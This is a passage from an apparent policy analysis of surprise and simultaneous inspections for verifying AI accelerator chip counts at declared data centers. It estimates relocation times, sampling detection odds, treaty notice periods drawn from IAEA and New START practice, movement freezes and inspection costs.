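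| What moves | Shown to inspectors as | Short drive | Day's drive | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 loose modules | Standing in the room | 6–27 hours (estimated) | 15–36 hours (estimated) | 13–50 hours (estimated) |
| 1,000 loose modules | Powered on in servers | 10–65 hours (estimated) | 19–74 hours (estimated) | 20–88 hours (estimated) |
| 125 eight-chip servers | Standing in the room | 4–15 hours (estimated) | 13–24 hours (estimated) | 11–38 hours (estimated) |
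| 125 eight-chip servers | Powered on | 6–34 hours (estimated) | 15–43 hours (estimated) | 15–57 hours (estimated) |
| 14 racks of 72 chips | Standing in the room | 5 hours–2 days (estimated) | 14 hours–2.5 days (estimated) | 12 hours–3 days (estimated) |
| 14 racks of 72 chips | Powered on | 10 hours–7 days (estimated) | 19 hours–7.5 days (estimated) | 17 hours–8 days (estimated) |
| Any of these | Working in a cluster | Add 1–19 days (estimated) | Add 1–19 days (estimated) | Add 1–19 days (estimated) |
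| Racks of ordinary servers, for comparison | Moved out of the old site | 4 days for the whole site (reported, Shadowserver) | 3 days for over 700 racks (reported, Business Insider) | No report |
| Racks of ordinary servers, for comparison | Powered on | 5–6 days for the whole site (reported, Shadowserver) | No report | No report |

Getting the cluster working adds between one day, if the old network cables and software settings are still in place, and 19 days, which is how long xAI took with new equipment. This estimate is the least certain in the table.

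A few simple trials would narrow these ranges considerably. The most useful would time a practiced crew removing an eight-chip server, driving it across town and switching it on again. Public timings also seem to be lacking for moving a used 72-chip rack and for sending AI servers by air at short notice. The failure rate of machines moved hastily and without packaging is also unknown, and a state would want to know it before relying on those machines to fill a gap.

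## How little warning must the inspected state get?

The inspected state must get less warning than it needs to bring in the first missing chips. Suppose those chips are in air-cooled servers an hour's drive away, and crews work at the speeds assumed in the ten-site example. The limit is then about two and a half hours if inspectors only count chips, and three hours and 45 minutes if they also switch them on. Most arms-control inspections give the state far more warning, although some treaties restrict what it may move in the meantime.

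### Warning time and relocation time

Warning time, or W, starts when the state learns which site the inspectors will visit and ends when it can no longer bring anything in. Relocation time, or L, starts with the order to move a chip and ends when staff can show that chip at the new site. For a large move, L is the time until the first chips are ready, because the rest follow.

If W is shorter than L, nothing arrives in time. If W is longer, the number of chips that arrive is at most

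r × (W − L)

where r is the number of chips an hour that the slowest stage of the move can handle. The slowest stage is usually fitting servers into racks.

The earlier estimate of just over eight hours for moving 125 servers follows this pattern. The first server is running after three hours and 45 minutes, and the crews then install about 213 chips an hour.

Extra crews raise r but hardly change L. Each extra hour of driving adds an hour to L, so inspectors who don't know where a covert site is should assume it is close. Even if it were next door, removing, loading and unloading the first servers would take about an hour and a half.

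A state could shorten L further by keeping 1,000 chips loaded on trucks at a central point. If every site were an hour away, the chips could be in the room 90 minutes after the order. They would do no computing while they waited, so the state could use only 9,000 of the 10,000 chips it had diverted. The chips on the trucks would also have the wrong identifiers for most of the sites, so this works only against inspectors who count chips without checking the register.

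### A worked example of recall

In this illustrative example, a declared site lists 10,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are in use at a covert site. Inspectors plan to check 45 chips, which they will choose at random from the register after they arrive.

Suppose L is eight hours. Given the handling times above, the covert site is then about five hours' drive away. Suppose r is 720 chips an hour, which is ten 72-chip racks or 90 eight-chip servers. Handling 90 servers an hour at the receiving end would take about 68 two-person crews, which is a lot of people but not too many for a government.

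| Warning time | Chips back | Chips still missing | Chance that inspectors find a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours or less | 0 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 8.5 hours | 360 | 640 | 95% |
| 9 hours | 720 | 280 | 72% |
| 9.25 hours | 900 | 100 | 36% |
| About 9.4 hours or more | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The last column comes from a standard sampling formula. If m of the N listed chips are still missing and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

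P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

m/N is the chance that any one chosen chip is missing, so 1 − m/N is the chance that it is there. Raising that to the power n gives the chance that all n chips are there and the inspectors notice nothing. With 1,000 chips missing, that chance is 0.9⁴⁵, or just under 1 percent, which gives the 99 percent chance of detection in the table. The formula allows for picking the same chip twice, which inspectors would not do, but correcting for this changes the results by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

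A sample of 45 chips is fairly demanding by nuclear standards. IAEA (1985), a booklet on how the agency carries out its inspections, gives 90 to 95 percent as the detection probability to use when planning checks on nuclear material. If 1,000 of 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors could reach that probability by checking 22 to 29 chips.

Inspectors have to choose each chip in the sample separately, because chips are likely to go missing a whole server at a time. If one in ten servers is absent, checking all 48 chips in six servers is easier but gives only a 47 percent chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 45 servers gives a chance of about 99 percent.

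Bringing back only some of the chips helps the state little. If it returned more than a third of them, inspectors would still find a gap 95 percent of the time. Even with only 100 missing, the state would have about a 1 percent chance of passing ten such inspections. Inspectors can also counter a partial recall, though not a complete one, by sampling more chips. A sample of about 300 would restore a 95 percent chance of finding a gap when 100 are missing.

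In this example, about 83 minutes separate near-certain detection from no detection. A guard who can't find the right key, or a long argument over paperwork at the gate, could cause that much delay. The IAEA lists "simulated difficulties" in access among the concealment methods inspectors should expect. The same list includes material "borrowed" from other areas or taken from unreported stocks, and dummy fuel assemblies. So more than 40 years ago, nuclear inspectors were already planning for tactics much like borrowing, recall and substitution.

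The calculation assumes that the state does not know which 45 chips the inspectors will choose. If the inspectors sent the list ahead, the state would only have to bring back the four or five missing chips on it, so r would hardly matter and the state would succeed if W were slightly longer than L. If chips can still enter the building during the visit, the inspectors should also announce their choices a few at a time, so that the state cannot fetch the later ones while the inspectors examine the first.

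### What adds to the formal notice

The notice period in a treaty is only part of W. Suppose an inspectorate names the site when it applies for visas, and the visas take two days. The flight and border checks then take 12 hours, the drive takes three, and a safety briefing takes one. This gives the state 64 hours to bring chips back, whatever notice period the treaty sets. If the inspectors instead name the site at the airport, after border checks, the state has four hours. In the worked example, the state could recall every chip in 64 hours but none in four.

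Approving inspectors can also take weeks. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state has 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector (Sokolski, *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*). This need not add to W if the state approves inspectors in advance without learning where they will go.

The US and Russia dealt with most of these delays beforehand under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side kept a list of up to 300 approved inspectors, and the other side issued their visas in advance. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also required standing clearance numbers for the inspectors' aircraft. The teams could therefore fly in without revealing which base they wanted to see.

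After the inspectors landed, however, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the host's escorts decide how they traveled within the country. The escorts had up to 24 hours to bring the team to a site after it named one. A host that wanted more time could take a slow road and still meet the deadline. Data center inspectors would be better protected against such delays if they had their own vehicles, or if the deadline depended on the distance to the site.

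Leaks also add to W. If someone tells the state about a visit a day before the inspectors announce it, two hours' notice becomes 26. The state might learn the destination from a hotel booking, a hacked email account or a member of the inspectorate's staff. The simplest protection is for nobody to know the destination in advance, which the team could ensure by drawing the site at random after landing, in front of its hosts.

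Inspectors sometimes have a particular reason to visit one site, such as a tip from an intelligence agency, and a random draw might not pick it. They could keep random draws for routine visits and tell very few people about the targeted ones. They could also give suspicious sites a greater chance of being drawn, although the hosts would then have to trust a method they could not fully see.

The inspectors' arrival is itself a warning. New START gave each country two airports as points of entry and assigned every base to one of them, so the inspectors' choice of airport ruled out some of the bases. A state with ten declared sites might start loading trucks whenever inspectors landed, before it knew where they were going. That would be expensive if inspectors came often, since the state would have to shut down diverted chips for every false alarm. Stationing inspectors permanently in the country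 would remove this warning, along with the need for visas and flights.

### Notice periods in existing treaties

The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for all others. Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, quotes these terms and concludes that such inspections hardly take a state by surprise. However, according to the IAEA booklet, a fraction of routine inspections may be unannounced. For those, W is only the time from when the inspectors reach the gate until the state can no longer bring anything in.

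Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access. Its model text normally requires 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for places on a site that inspectors ask to see as part of a visit to that site. Baker describes the protocol more broadly, as cutting the notice for inspections from 24 hours to two, or less in exceptional circumstances. Applied to data centers, the model text's two-hour rule would help inspectors who were already in one building and wanted to see the next, but it would not help them arrive by surprise.

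These periods suit nuclear material better than chips. The IAEA bases its target time for detecting a diversion on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to a year for natural uranium. By the same reasoning, the notice period for chips would depend on how long it takes to move them, which is a matter of hours.

New START came closer to that. It entered into force on February 5, 2011 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017), and expired in February 2026. Inspectors announced their visit in advance but named the base only after landing, within four hours of their arrival. The host then had one hour to restrict movement there.

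Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a slower timetable. A member that suspects a violation can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can then dispute the boundary of the area the team wants to inspect, and it may take up to 108 hours after the landing to let the team inside. That adds up to five days. As far as is publicly known, no state has demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether the deadlines would hold.

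The table below applies each rule to the worked example, in which the state needs 8 hours to bring back its first chip and about 9.4 hours to bring back all 1,000. It leaves out leaks and delays at the gate.

| Rule | Longest warning under the rule | Chips back in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, most routine inspections | One week if the notice is the minimum | All 1,000 |
| IAEA, some routine inspections | 24 hours if the notice is the minimum | All 1,000 |
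| IAEA, unannounced inspection | Almost none | None |
| Additional Protocol, another place on the same site | 2 hours if the notice is the minimum | None |
| New START, if the host obeys the movement restrictions and they cover arrivals | 1 hour | None |
| New START, if chips can arrive until the inspection begins | About 25 hours | All 1,000 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | About 120 hours if the notice is the minimum | All 1,000 |

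A state can also use a treaty's own exceptions to keep inspectors out. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed by May 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022). That August, Russia withdrew its bases from inspection. It relied on a clause, quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, that let a party temporarily exempt facilities "in exceptional cases". The negotiators had meant the clause for rare events such as a natural disaster at a base.

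Russia acted openly, and nobody has suggested that it was hiding the fact that missiles were missing. But a state with missing chips could use a similar clause to exempt the chosen site, claiming a fire or a power failure, and then take a week to bring in chips from other data centers. To prevent this, a chip treaty could require that nothing enter or leave an exempted site until inspectors have counted the chips there.

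### Stopping movement before the inspectors arrive

A movement freeze is a rule that no listed chips may enter or leave a site after inspectors have named it. If the freeze works, W ends when the freeze begins, however long the inspectors take to arrive. A freeze that began within an hour, as New START's restrictions did, would be fast enough to stop the state from bringing chips back even from the building next door.

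New START's restrictions covered missiles, heavy bombers and missile submarines, as well as containers and vehicles big enough to hold a missile. Once the inspectors had arrived and finished their briefing, nothing of that size could leave the base until they had examined it or agreed to let it go. The host also had to tell them in writing what had been at the base when the restrictions began. Such a statement would be just as useful for chips, because an operator that had submitted a list within an hour of the announcement could not change it later to match whatever had arrived since.

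A data center would need a different kind of freeze in two respects, though. First, an inspector looking for missing chips needs to know what comes in. New START set maximum numbers, so its inspectors worried mainly about surplus missiles leaving before they could count them. In challenge inspections, the inspected state must likewise start recording the vehicles that leave the area, but not those that enter.

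New START's rules accounted for arrivals. Some bases had several separate inspection areas linked by roads, and the *Annex on Inspection Activities* exempted containers and vehicles on those roads until they reached one of the areas. Many data centers are also campuses with several buildings. If a chip treaty copied the exemption, a truck full of servers could wait on an internal road and unload wherever servers were missing. The freeze would therefore have to cover the whole campus, including the roads and any truck already on them.

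An accelerator module is also much smaller than a long-range missile, which needs a very large vehicle. The module fits in a backpack, so a rule based on container size would have to cover almost every vehicle and much of the staff's luggage. For a day or two, it may be simpler to turn away all deliveries except food, fuel and urgent spare parts, and to search those.

The inspected state would have to enforce the freeze itself until the inspectors arrived. Under New START, a host that ignored the restrictions risked being caught by satellites, which can see a missile on a transporter but would probably miss servers at a covered loading dock. Without cameras or seals on a data center's doors, inspectors would have only the state's word that it observed the freeze for the first few hours, so they should assume that W continues until one of them is watching the entrances.

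Getting a few people there quickly is therefore worthwhile. Two inspectors who live nearby could reach the gate in an hour and watch the docks while the rest of the team traveled. They would need enough colleagues to cover every entrance, and the right to see inside arriving vehicles. They would also need to watch the doors between halls, to prevent the state from borrowing chips from other halls in the building.

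### The excuse that the chips have just left

Even with a perfect freeze, the operator can still claim that a missing chip went out for repair yesterday. The suggested answer to this excuse is a minimum holding period, which Baker compares to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations".

In a mailbox system, the operator of a nuclear plant regularly records what it has received, made or shipped, and cannot change the entries afterward. Mailboxes were originally locked containers but are now computerized. The operator also agrees to keep material on site for a set time. Inspectors arrive at short notice, open the mailbox and compare its entries with what they find. The operator made the entries before it knew about the inspection, so it could not have tailored them to what the inspectors would find.

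For chips, an operator could record every planned shipment several days before it leaves, listing each chip's identifier and destination. The lead time must be longer than any warning the state is likely to get, or the operator could still invent a shipment after hearing that inspectors were coming. If a chip was absent, inspectors could look for it at its recorded destination, or count it as missing if no shipment had been recorded.

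A holding period also makes it pointless to disguise borrowing as an ordinary transfer. If the operator recorded the arrival of 1,000 chips from another site, the register would list 11,000 chips at a site that held only 10,000, so the gap would be as large as before. Those chips would also have to stay for the full period, so they could not fill a gap elsewhere.

Honest absences should be rare enough that a large number of missing chips would stand out. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips sends 2 percent of them away for repair each year, for 30 days each. About 16 would be away at any one time, and a sample of 45 would include one of them in roughly 7 percent of inspections. The chance of finding four or more absent chips in the sample would be about one in a million. If 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would expect to find four or five absent. An operator who said these had all just left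 for repair would be hard to believe, even before inspectors checked the mailbox.

A large declared absence could be genuine, for example if a company were replacing a whole hall of old chips. New START had a rule for a similar problem. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the inspectors could choose another base or go home without losing one of their ten yearly inspections of this type. The thresholds were 30 percent for submarine-launched missiles and 70 percent for bombers. A similar rule for data centers would stop a state from wasting inspections of a site by declaring that most of its chips are absent.

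Holding periods would be a nuisance for operators, who could not quickly send surplus servers to a site that needed them and would have to store broken chips until the period ended. Inspectors could reduce the problem by letting operators send broken chips for repair immediately, if the repair site was also declared.

### Secrecy, safety and interrupted work

The objections to surprise visits are serious, especially since some data centers are used for military or commercially secret work. Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see on-site inspections as intrusive and as a threat to their sovereignty. Baker expects the companies and agencies that use the chips to fear that inspectors could be spies or saboteurs. Shorter notice gives these users less time to hide secrets unrelated to the treaty.

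Baker answers that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These disclosures are a reasonable precedent for admitting inspectors, but a weaker one for admitting them within hours. Baker also thinks states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a relatively low priority.

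The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see but still lets them answer the question they came with. During a challenge inspection, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. New START inspectors counted the covered warheads on a missile and could examine the covers beforehand. Only the host could take photographs, which it did when the inspectors asked. Inspectors could likewise count chips without access to the data or software on them. Staff could switch off screens and cover network equipment, then escort the inspectors to the 45 servers they had chosen.

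These preparations take time, and a state could use the same hours to bring chips back. Inspectors could address this by freezing chip movements before they start counting. The freeze could begin within an hour of the announcement, while the state took until the next morning to cover what it wanted to hide. Secrecy would justify delaying entry to the halls, but not delaying surveillance of the loading docks, where inspectors would see much less.

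Delays for safety reasons call for similar treatment. Visitors to a data center need to know about high voltages, heavy equipment and, in some halls, pressurized coolant. New START limited the briefing and other preliminaries at the base to one hour. The IAEA treats a lack of access for safety reasons as an anomaly that it must follow up, in the same category as an outright refusal. Such a rule keeps a dishonest operator from using safety to gain time without prompting a follow-up, and it does little harm to an honest one, which can explain the problem and let inspectors in once the danger has passed.

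A freeze interrupts deliveries, but the chips can keep running while the inspectors wait. The check might take each chosen server offline for an hour. For 45 eight-chip servers, that is 360 chip-hours, or 0.15 percent of what 10,000 chips do in a day. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of the whole inspection system for AI chips, including interruptions, would be less than ten times the IAEA's, and possibly lower than the IAEA's.

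The loss could be greater if all 10,000 chips were training one model together, because removing a single server might stop the whole run. An hour's stop would waste 10,000 chip-hours, or about 4 percent of the day's work, and taking the 45 servers offline one after another could stop the run for almost two days. Developers save a run's progress at regular intervals, so as long as someone was watching the doors, inspectors could wait for the next save and then have all 45 servers taken offline at once.

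## When must several sites be inspected at the same time?

Inspectors who only count chips need to visit several sites at once whenever the state has time to move chips between them. If the state has a few hours' warning, this may mean visiting two data centers in the same city, and with a day's warning it could mean visiting every declared site in the country. Nobody seems to have published calculations of which sites need simultaneous inspections for AI chips, but the IAEA has faced the same problem with nuclear fuel since at least the 1980s. Comparing serial numbers could make some of the visits unnecessary.

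### What a simultaneous count proves

If k sites each show n chips at the same moment, the state has at least

k × n

chips, because a chip can't be in two places at once. If inspectors see 10,000 chips at each of three sites at noon, the state has at least 30,000. If the sites show different numbers, inspectors add them up.

Counting the chips at a site establishes only how many are there at the time. They may have arrived that morning from an uninspected or covert site, and they may leave again that evening.

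If inspectors count 10,000 chips at each of three sites but visit each site on a different day, they can be sure of only 10,000 chips in total, because the state could have moved the same chips between visits. Financial auditors often count a company's stock at several warehouses on the same date for this reason.

In the ten-site example, the state lists 100,000 chips and has 90,000 at its declared sites. If it can move them freely, it can fill any nine sites, so inspectors could count nine at once and find nothing wrong. They would have to count all ten at once to discover that one was empty.

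| Sites counted at once | Chips the state must bring in | Average loan from each uncounted site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 111 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Nobody left to lend |

Counting a second site at the same time would barely hinder this state, which could still borrow servers from eight others. Even with five sites under inspection, each could borrow from a different partner. Borrowing becomes difficult only when nearly all the sites are inspected at once. To fill nine sites, the state would have to take 1,125 servers out of the tenth. With the 20 crews assumed earlier, just removing them would take 28 hours. A count of nine sites would therefore probably catch a state that had less than a day's warning, even though the tenth site has enough servers to fill the gaps.

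Larger shortages are easier to expose. If only 75,000 chips remained, the state could fill only seven sites, and inspectors would find the shortage by counting any eight at once. For any shortage of up to 10,000 chips, they would need to count all ten.

### Which sites can help each other

Distance limits which sites the state can borrow chips from. At the crew speeds assumed earlier, removing, loading and unloading the first server takes an hour and a half, which leaves the rest of the warning time for driving. With W hours' warning, chips can come from any site within W − 1.5 hours' drive. At 80 kilometers an hour, that is 40 kilometers with two hours' warning, 200 with four, and 1,800 with a day. Aircraft could bring chips from much farther away.

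Suppose the state gets six hours' warning, and its ten sites form five pairs. The two sites in each pair are an hour apart, but different pairs are at least five hours apart, which is too far to move chips between them in time. The state lists 20,000 chips at each pair but keeps only 18,000 there.

If inspectors visit only one site in a pair, the state can move 1,000 chips there from the other site in time, and the inspectors find nothing missing. If a second team inspects the other site at the same time, the two teams can count at most 18,000 chips, and the state has no other site close enough to supply the missing 2,000. Two simultaneous visits are now enough, whereas ten would be needed if the state could move chips freely.

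The state could respond by taking all 10,000 missing chips from one pair and keeping the other four pairs full. Inspectors who visited a random pair would then have a one in five chance of finding the shortage. If they chose a pair at random each time, their chance would rise to 67 percent after five visits and 89 percent after ten.

Inspectors should draw each pair of sites at random. If they worked through the pairs in a known order, the state would have weeks after one pair passed to truck its chips to the next, which is enough time to move them between any two sites. Each draw also has to include pairs that inspectors have just visited, or the state could safely leave those pairs short of chips for a while.

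Sites won't always fall into separate groups. Suppose sites A, B, C and D lie in that order along a highway, and each can get chips in time only from its neighbors. Each should have 10,000 chips but has only 9,000, and inspectors count A, B and C at the same time. B can send 1,000 chips to A, C can send 2,000 to B, and D can send 3,000 to C. The inspectors then find 10,000 chips at each site they count, even though D is too far from A and B to send chips directly to either in time. To prevent this, inspectors would have to extend the count along the highway until no counted site had an uncounted neighbor.

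Freezing movement at one site would break this chain. If nothing could leave C, inspectors could count A and B and ignore D. The freeze would have to begin within about an hour of the announcement, before the first truck left C.

Sites also need compatible hardware to hide missing chips by lending to each other. A data center full of Google's TPUs can't replace another site's missing H100s if inspectors can tell the two apart. Grouping sites by chip model as well as distance could make the groups much smaller, at least in a country that uses several kinds of chip.

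Counting chips at every site that could lend them, all at the same time, prevents borrowing between those sites even if the state knows the count is coming. Inspectors could announce a count of all ten sites a month ahead, and the state would still have only 90,000 chips at them. But a month would be long enough to borrow 10,000 similar chips from a friendly country or rent them from a company abroad. Inspectors who give more warning therefore have to look more widely for possible lenders.

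### How close together the counts must be

The teams need to finish counting before any chip that one team has already counted could reach another team, but they don't need to start at exactly the same time. If two sites are an hour apart, the teams have about two and a half hours from the start of the first count to the end of the last. If the sites are ten hours apart, they have about eleven and a half hours.

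A full count might not fit into two and a half hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 eight-chip servers. One inspector checking a server every minute would take about 21 hours, so each site would need nine inspectors to finish in time. Unless they opened some of the servers, they would also miss any that looked normal from outside but had empty sockets. Checking a random sample is much quicker, and it addresses this risk if inspectors open the servers they pick.

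Inspectors could instead stop all movement at all the sites and count them one after another. If nothing enters or leaves any site between the first count and the last, the total will be the same as in a simultaneous count. One team could then cover ten sites in two weeks.

But somebody has to watch the doors for those two weeks. If each site had two entrances and one inspector watched each entrance in eight-hour shifts, ten sites would need 60 inspectors. Sending ten small teams on the same day would probably be cheaper. A long freeze makes more sense if cameras or seals can replace most of the inspectors.

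### Recall from a covert site

Simultaneous counts stop borrowing, because the state runs out of chips to lend, but they don't stop recall. If the state returns all 10,000 missing chips from the covert site before the count, every declared site will be full. The inspectors will correctly conclude that the state has 100,000 chips, but they won't know that 10,000 of them are normally used at the covert site.

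Counting all the sites together makes recall a larger transport job. In the earlier recall example, bringing back the 1,000 chips for one site took about 9.4 hours, most of it spent waiting for the first ones. If a single covert site had to supply all ten declared sites at the same total rate, recall would take about 22 hours.

The state could shorten this time by hiring more crews or spreading the diverted chips among several covert sites. With ten covert sites, each near a different declared site and with its own crews, it would again need only 9.4 hours. But it would also need ten secret buildings with power and cooling, and many more people would know about them.

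The state would also have to shut down its whole secret operation for a simultaneous inspection, whereas a visit to one site would take away only a tenth of its chips. If the chips were out of use for two days each time, one simultaneous inspection a year would reduce the state's secret computing by about half a percent, and monthly inspections would reduce it by almost 7 percent. Even the larger loss would probably not be enough to make the diversion pointless.

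A count announced a month ahead therefore deals with borrowing but leaves plenty of time for recall. Inspectors still need short-notice visits to catch recall, though they can visit one site at a time.

### How the IAEA deals with borrowed fuel

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because one batch of reactor fuel can look much like another. The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes ways a state might remove fuel from different kinds of reactor, and the check that should expose each one. If an operator hides the loss with fuel borrowed from another plant, that plant will be missing fuel, so the check is to inspect the plants simultaneously. Inspectors who see only one of them may find no sign of the deception, because the borrowed fuel is genuine.

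The booklet treats power stations with several reactors in much the same way. Inspectors should either check the fuel at all the reactors at the same time or use cameras and seals to keep an especially close watch on the reactors they aren't checking.

The IAEA also calls for simultaneous inspection at critical assemblies, which are research reactors for testing different arrangements of fuel. Their fuel can come in hundreds of thousands of small pieces, which staff could move between the reactor, the storeroom and the room where they prepare the fuel. Inspectors use seals during the count so that nobody can show them the same pieces twice.

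The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines simultaneous inspections as visits to two or more facilities at once or "within a short period of time", so that inspectors don't count the same material twice. The facilities may be of the same type, such as reactors that use the same kind of fuel, or handle the same material at different stages, such as a fuel factory and the reactors it supplies.

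Under the glossary, the IAEA may replace simultaneous inspections of fuel factories with random, short-notice ones. Sanborn and Lu report in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* that inspectors could get into the working area of a Swedish fuel factory within 30 minutes during a trial in 1995 and 1996. If data center inspectors could do the same, a second team would add little protection against borrowing servers from other sites, because none could arrive that quickly.

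### Treating several plants as one

The IAEA has also tried a "zone approach", which treats a group of plants as one. Inspectors normally keep a separate account for each plant and check material that passes between them. In a zone, they skip the checks on transfers within the group and verify the stock at all the plants at the same time. Inspectors also have to account for any material in transit between the plants that day, as Sanborn and Lu point out.

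The best-documented example of simultaneous inspection is a four-year trial in Canada in the 1980s, in a zone covering unused uranium fuel at four processing plants and a large number of reactors. According to Sanborn and Lu, who summarize the IAEA's 1987 account, the agency considered it a very credible threat that material would be borrowed from one site to hide a shortage at another. Checking every transfer between the plants would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, while arranging the simultaneous checks took only eight extra inspection days a year.

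The extra cost was presumably so low because inspectors already had to check the stock at most of these places, and the main change was doing it on the same dates. The scheduling caused practical problems, but the IAEA largely solved them. Where it couldn't line up the dates exactly, it used temporary measures, including unannounced inspections.

South Korea held a smaller trial in 1989 with one fuel factory and the eight reactors it supplied. Only two of the reactors had fresh fuel in stock, which made the simultaneous count much easier. The zone approach roughly halved the inspection effort at the factory. Sanborn and Lu also cite a theoretical study of 21 reactors and the four plants making their fuel, in which a zone approach saved about 30 percent of the total effort.

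In a 1987 paper that Sanborn and Lu summarize, Petit rejected the zone approach because he thought simultaneous inspections at many plants would be unworkable. He preferred to pick the inspection activities at each plant at random. The Canadian trial is fairly strong evidence against his objection, since the inspectors kept up their simultaneous checks for four years. But the trial tested the logistics with a cooperative government and dates set in advance. A government trying to hide something could delay one team at the gate while the others started work.

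A zone approach could suit a company that often moves chips between nearby data centers. Inspectors would count the chips at every site in the group on the same day and wouldn't need to check each transfer, so the company could move servers between buildings in the group without waiting for a holding period to end. But inspectors would know less about where each chip was between counts. That might be acceptable under a treaty that limits a country's total number of chips, but less so under one that limits what each site may do with them.

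The nuclear experts who reviewed the idea in 1991 also thought it more promising for natural and low-enriched uranium than for plants that handle plutonium, which is much closer to being usable in a bomb. If a treaty treated advanced AI chips as comparably sensitive, inspectors would probably want to check transfers as well.

The IAEA has since moved toward planning inspections for each country as a whole. The 2001 edition of its glossary already mentioned checks that inspectors coordinate across a country. According to *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024), this kind of planning has greatly reduced the inspection effort in Canada, although only two countries receive more.

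### What it would cost

The IAEA carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks in 2014, which took about 13,000 days in the field, including travel and rest. An average visit took just under five days of inspectors' time. The agency's regular budget for this work was €131 million, or about €10,000 for each day in the field. The budget also covered laboratories, cameras and office staff, and prices have risen since, so this gives only a rough idea of what a chip inspection would cost.

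A surprise visit to a data center would probably need a larger team than the average nuclear inspection. A team of four, for example, could have two people check chips and two watch the entrances. With a day of travel each way and a day on site, each visit would take 12 person-days.

| Sites visited at once | Inspectors and return trips | Days in the field | Cost at €10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
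| 2 | 8 | 24 | €240,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | €600,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 120 | €1.2 million |

Inspecting all ten sites every month would cost about €14 million and take 1,440 days in the field each year, or 11 percent of the days the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2014. That is a lot for one country, but the missing chips in this example are worth about $310 million.

Finding enough people on the same day may be harder than paying for them. Forty inspectors would be a seventh of the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. An inspectorate as large as the IAEA's could cover ten sites in one country fairly easily, but would struggle to do so in several countries in the same week. It could borrow staff from other departments to watch doors, since that takes much less training than examining a server. Having inspectors live in the country would also eliminate most of the travel days.

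The four inspector-days needed for the data center visit above don't look excessive by nuclear standards. The IAEA's 1985 booklet allows 5 to 8 inspector-days for the annual stock check at an ordinary power reactor, and 20 to 40 a year for one or two full stock checks at a large critical assembly. The IAEA warns that such comparisons can mislead, because a short visit to change the film in a camera counts as a full inspector-day.

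AI data centers can also be far larger than the ones in the example. xAI's Colossus reached about 200,000 chips, twice as many as all ten sites together. Those chips would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers. Looking at each server for a minute would take one inspector 417 hours, so counting them all within two and a half hours would take 167 inspectors.

Sampling avoids most of this work. If a tenth of the 200,000 chips at a site of this size were missing, or 20,000 chips, the earlier sample of 45 would work just as well. But to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 600.

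A country that keeps its chips at a few huge sites is easier to inspect all at once because fewer teams have to travel. The country could still move chips between halls or buildings within a site to deceive inspectors, so they might have to check several of these at the same time.

### Many small visits or a few large ones

With a fixed number of checks, inspectors can examine many chips at one site or a few chips at every site. The table compares three ways to check 50 chips in the ten-site example, where a tenth of the chips are missing. The sites are again in five pairs, and the state has enough crews to fill any one site with chips from its partner in time. After they arrive, inspectors pick random positions from the floor plan and look for a chip in each.

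| What the state does | 50 chips at one random site | 25 chips at each site in a random pair | 5 chips at each of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gaps open at all ten sites | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Spreads the gaps evenly and borrows within the pair | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Puts all the gaps in one pair and borrows within it | 0% | 20% | Over 99% |
| Days in the field | 12 | 24 | 120 |

If nothing moves and the gaps are evenly spread, all three plans work equally well, and the single large visit is by far the cheapest. Similarly, Sanborn and Lu describe a 1988 study in which Markin found that inspectors could get more from the same effort by visiting a random sample of sites than by visiting all of them, because every visit has fixed costs such as travel.

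Borrowing reverses that result, because the large visit to one site now finds nothing, however many chips the inspectors examine there. Visits to random pairs keep much of the saving that Markin described, as long as inspectors know which sites can lend each other chips. With the effort needed for one count at all ten sites, they could visit five random pairs over the course of a year. If the state had put all the gaps in one pair, these visits would have a 67 percent chance of finding them, compared with almost 100 percent for the single large count, but the state would risk discovery five times a year.

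The small visits also don't need to be thorough on their own. If a site is missing a tenth of its chips, five checks there would find a gap only 41 percent of the time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary uses 90 percent as its "high" detection probability and 20 percent as its "low" one. Each visit would fall well short of the high level, but the ten visits together comfortably exceed it.

Small visits are also quick. If staff took all five servers offline together and two inspectors spent ten minutes on each, the check would take 50 minutes, less than the 75 minutes it takes, at the speeds assumed earlier, to remove a server and fit it elsewhere in the same building. If all the teams started together, the state could not show them the same server twice, and the inspectors would not need colleagues at the entrances. Two people per site might then be enough, which would cut the time in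 the field for all ten sites from 120 days to 60.

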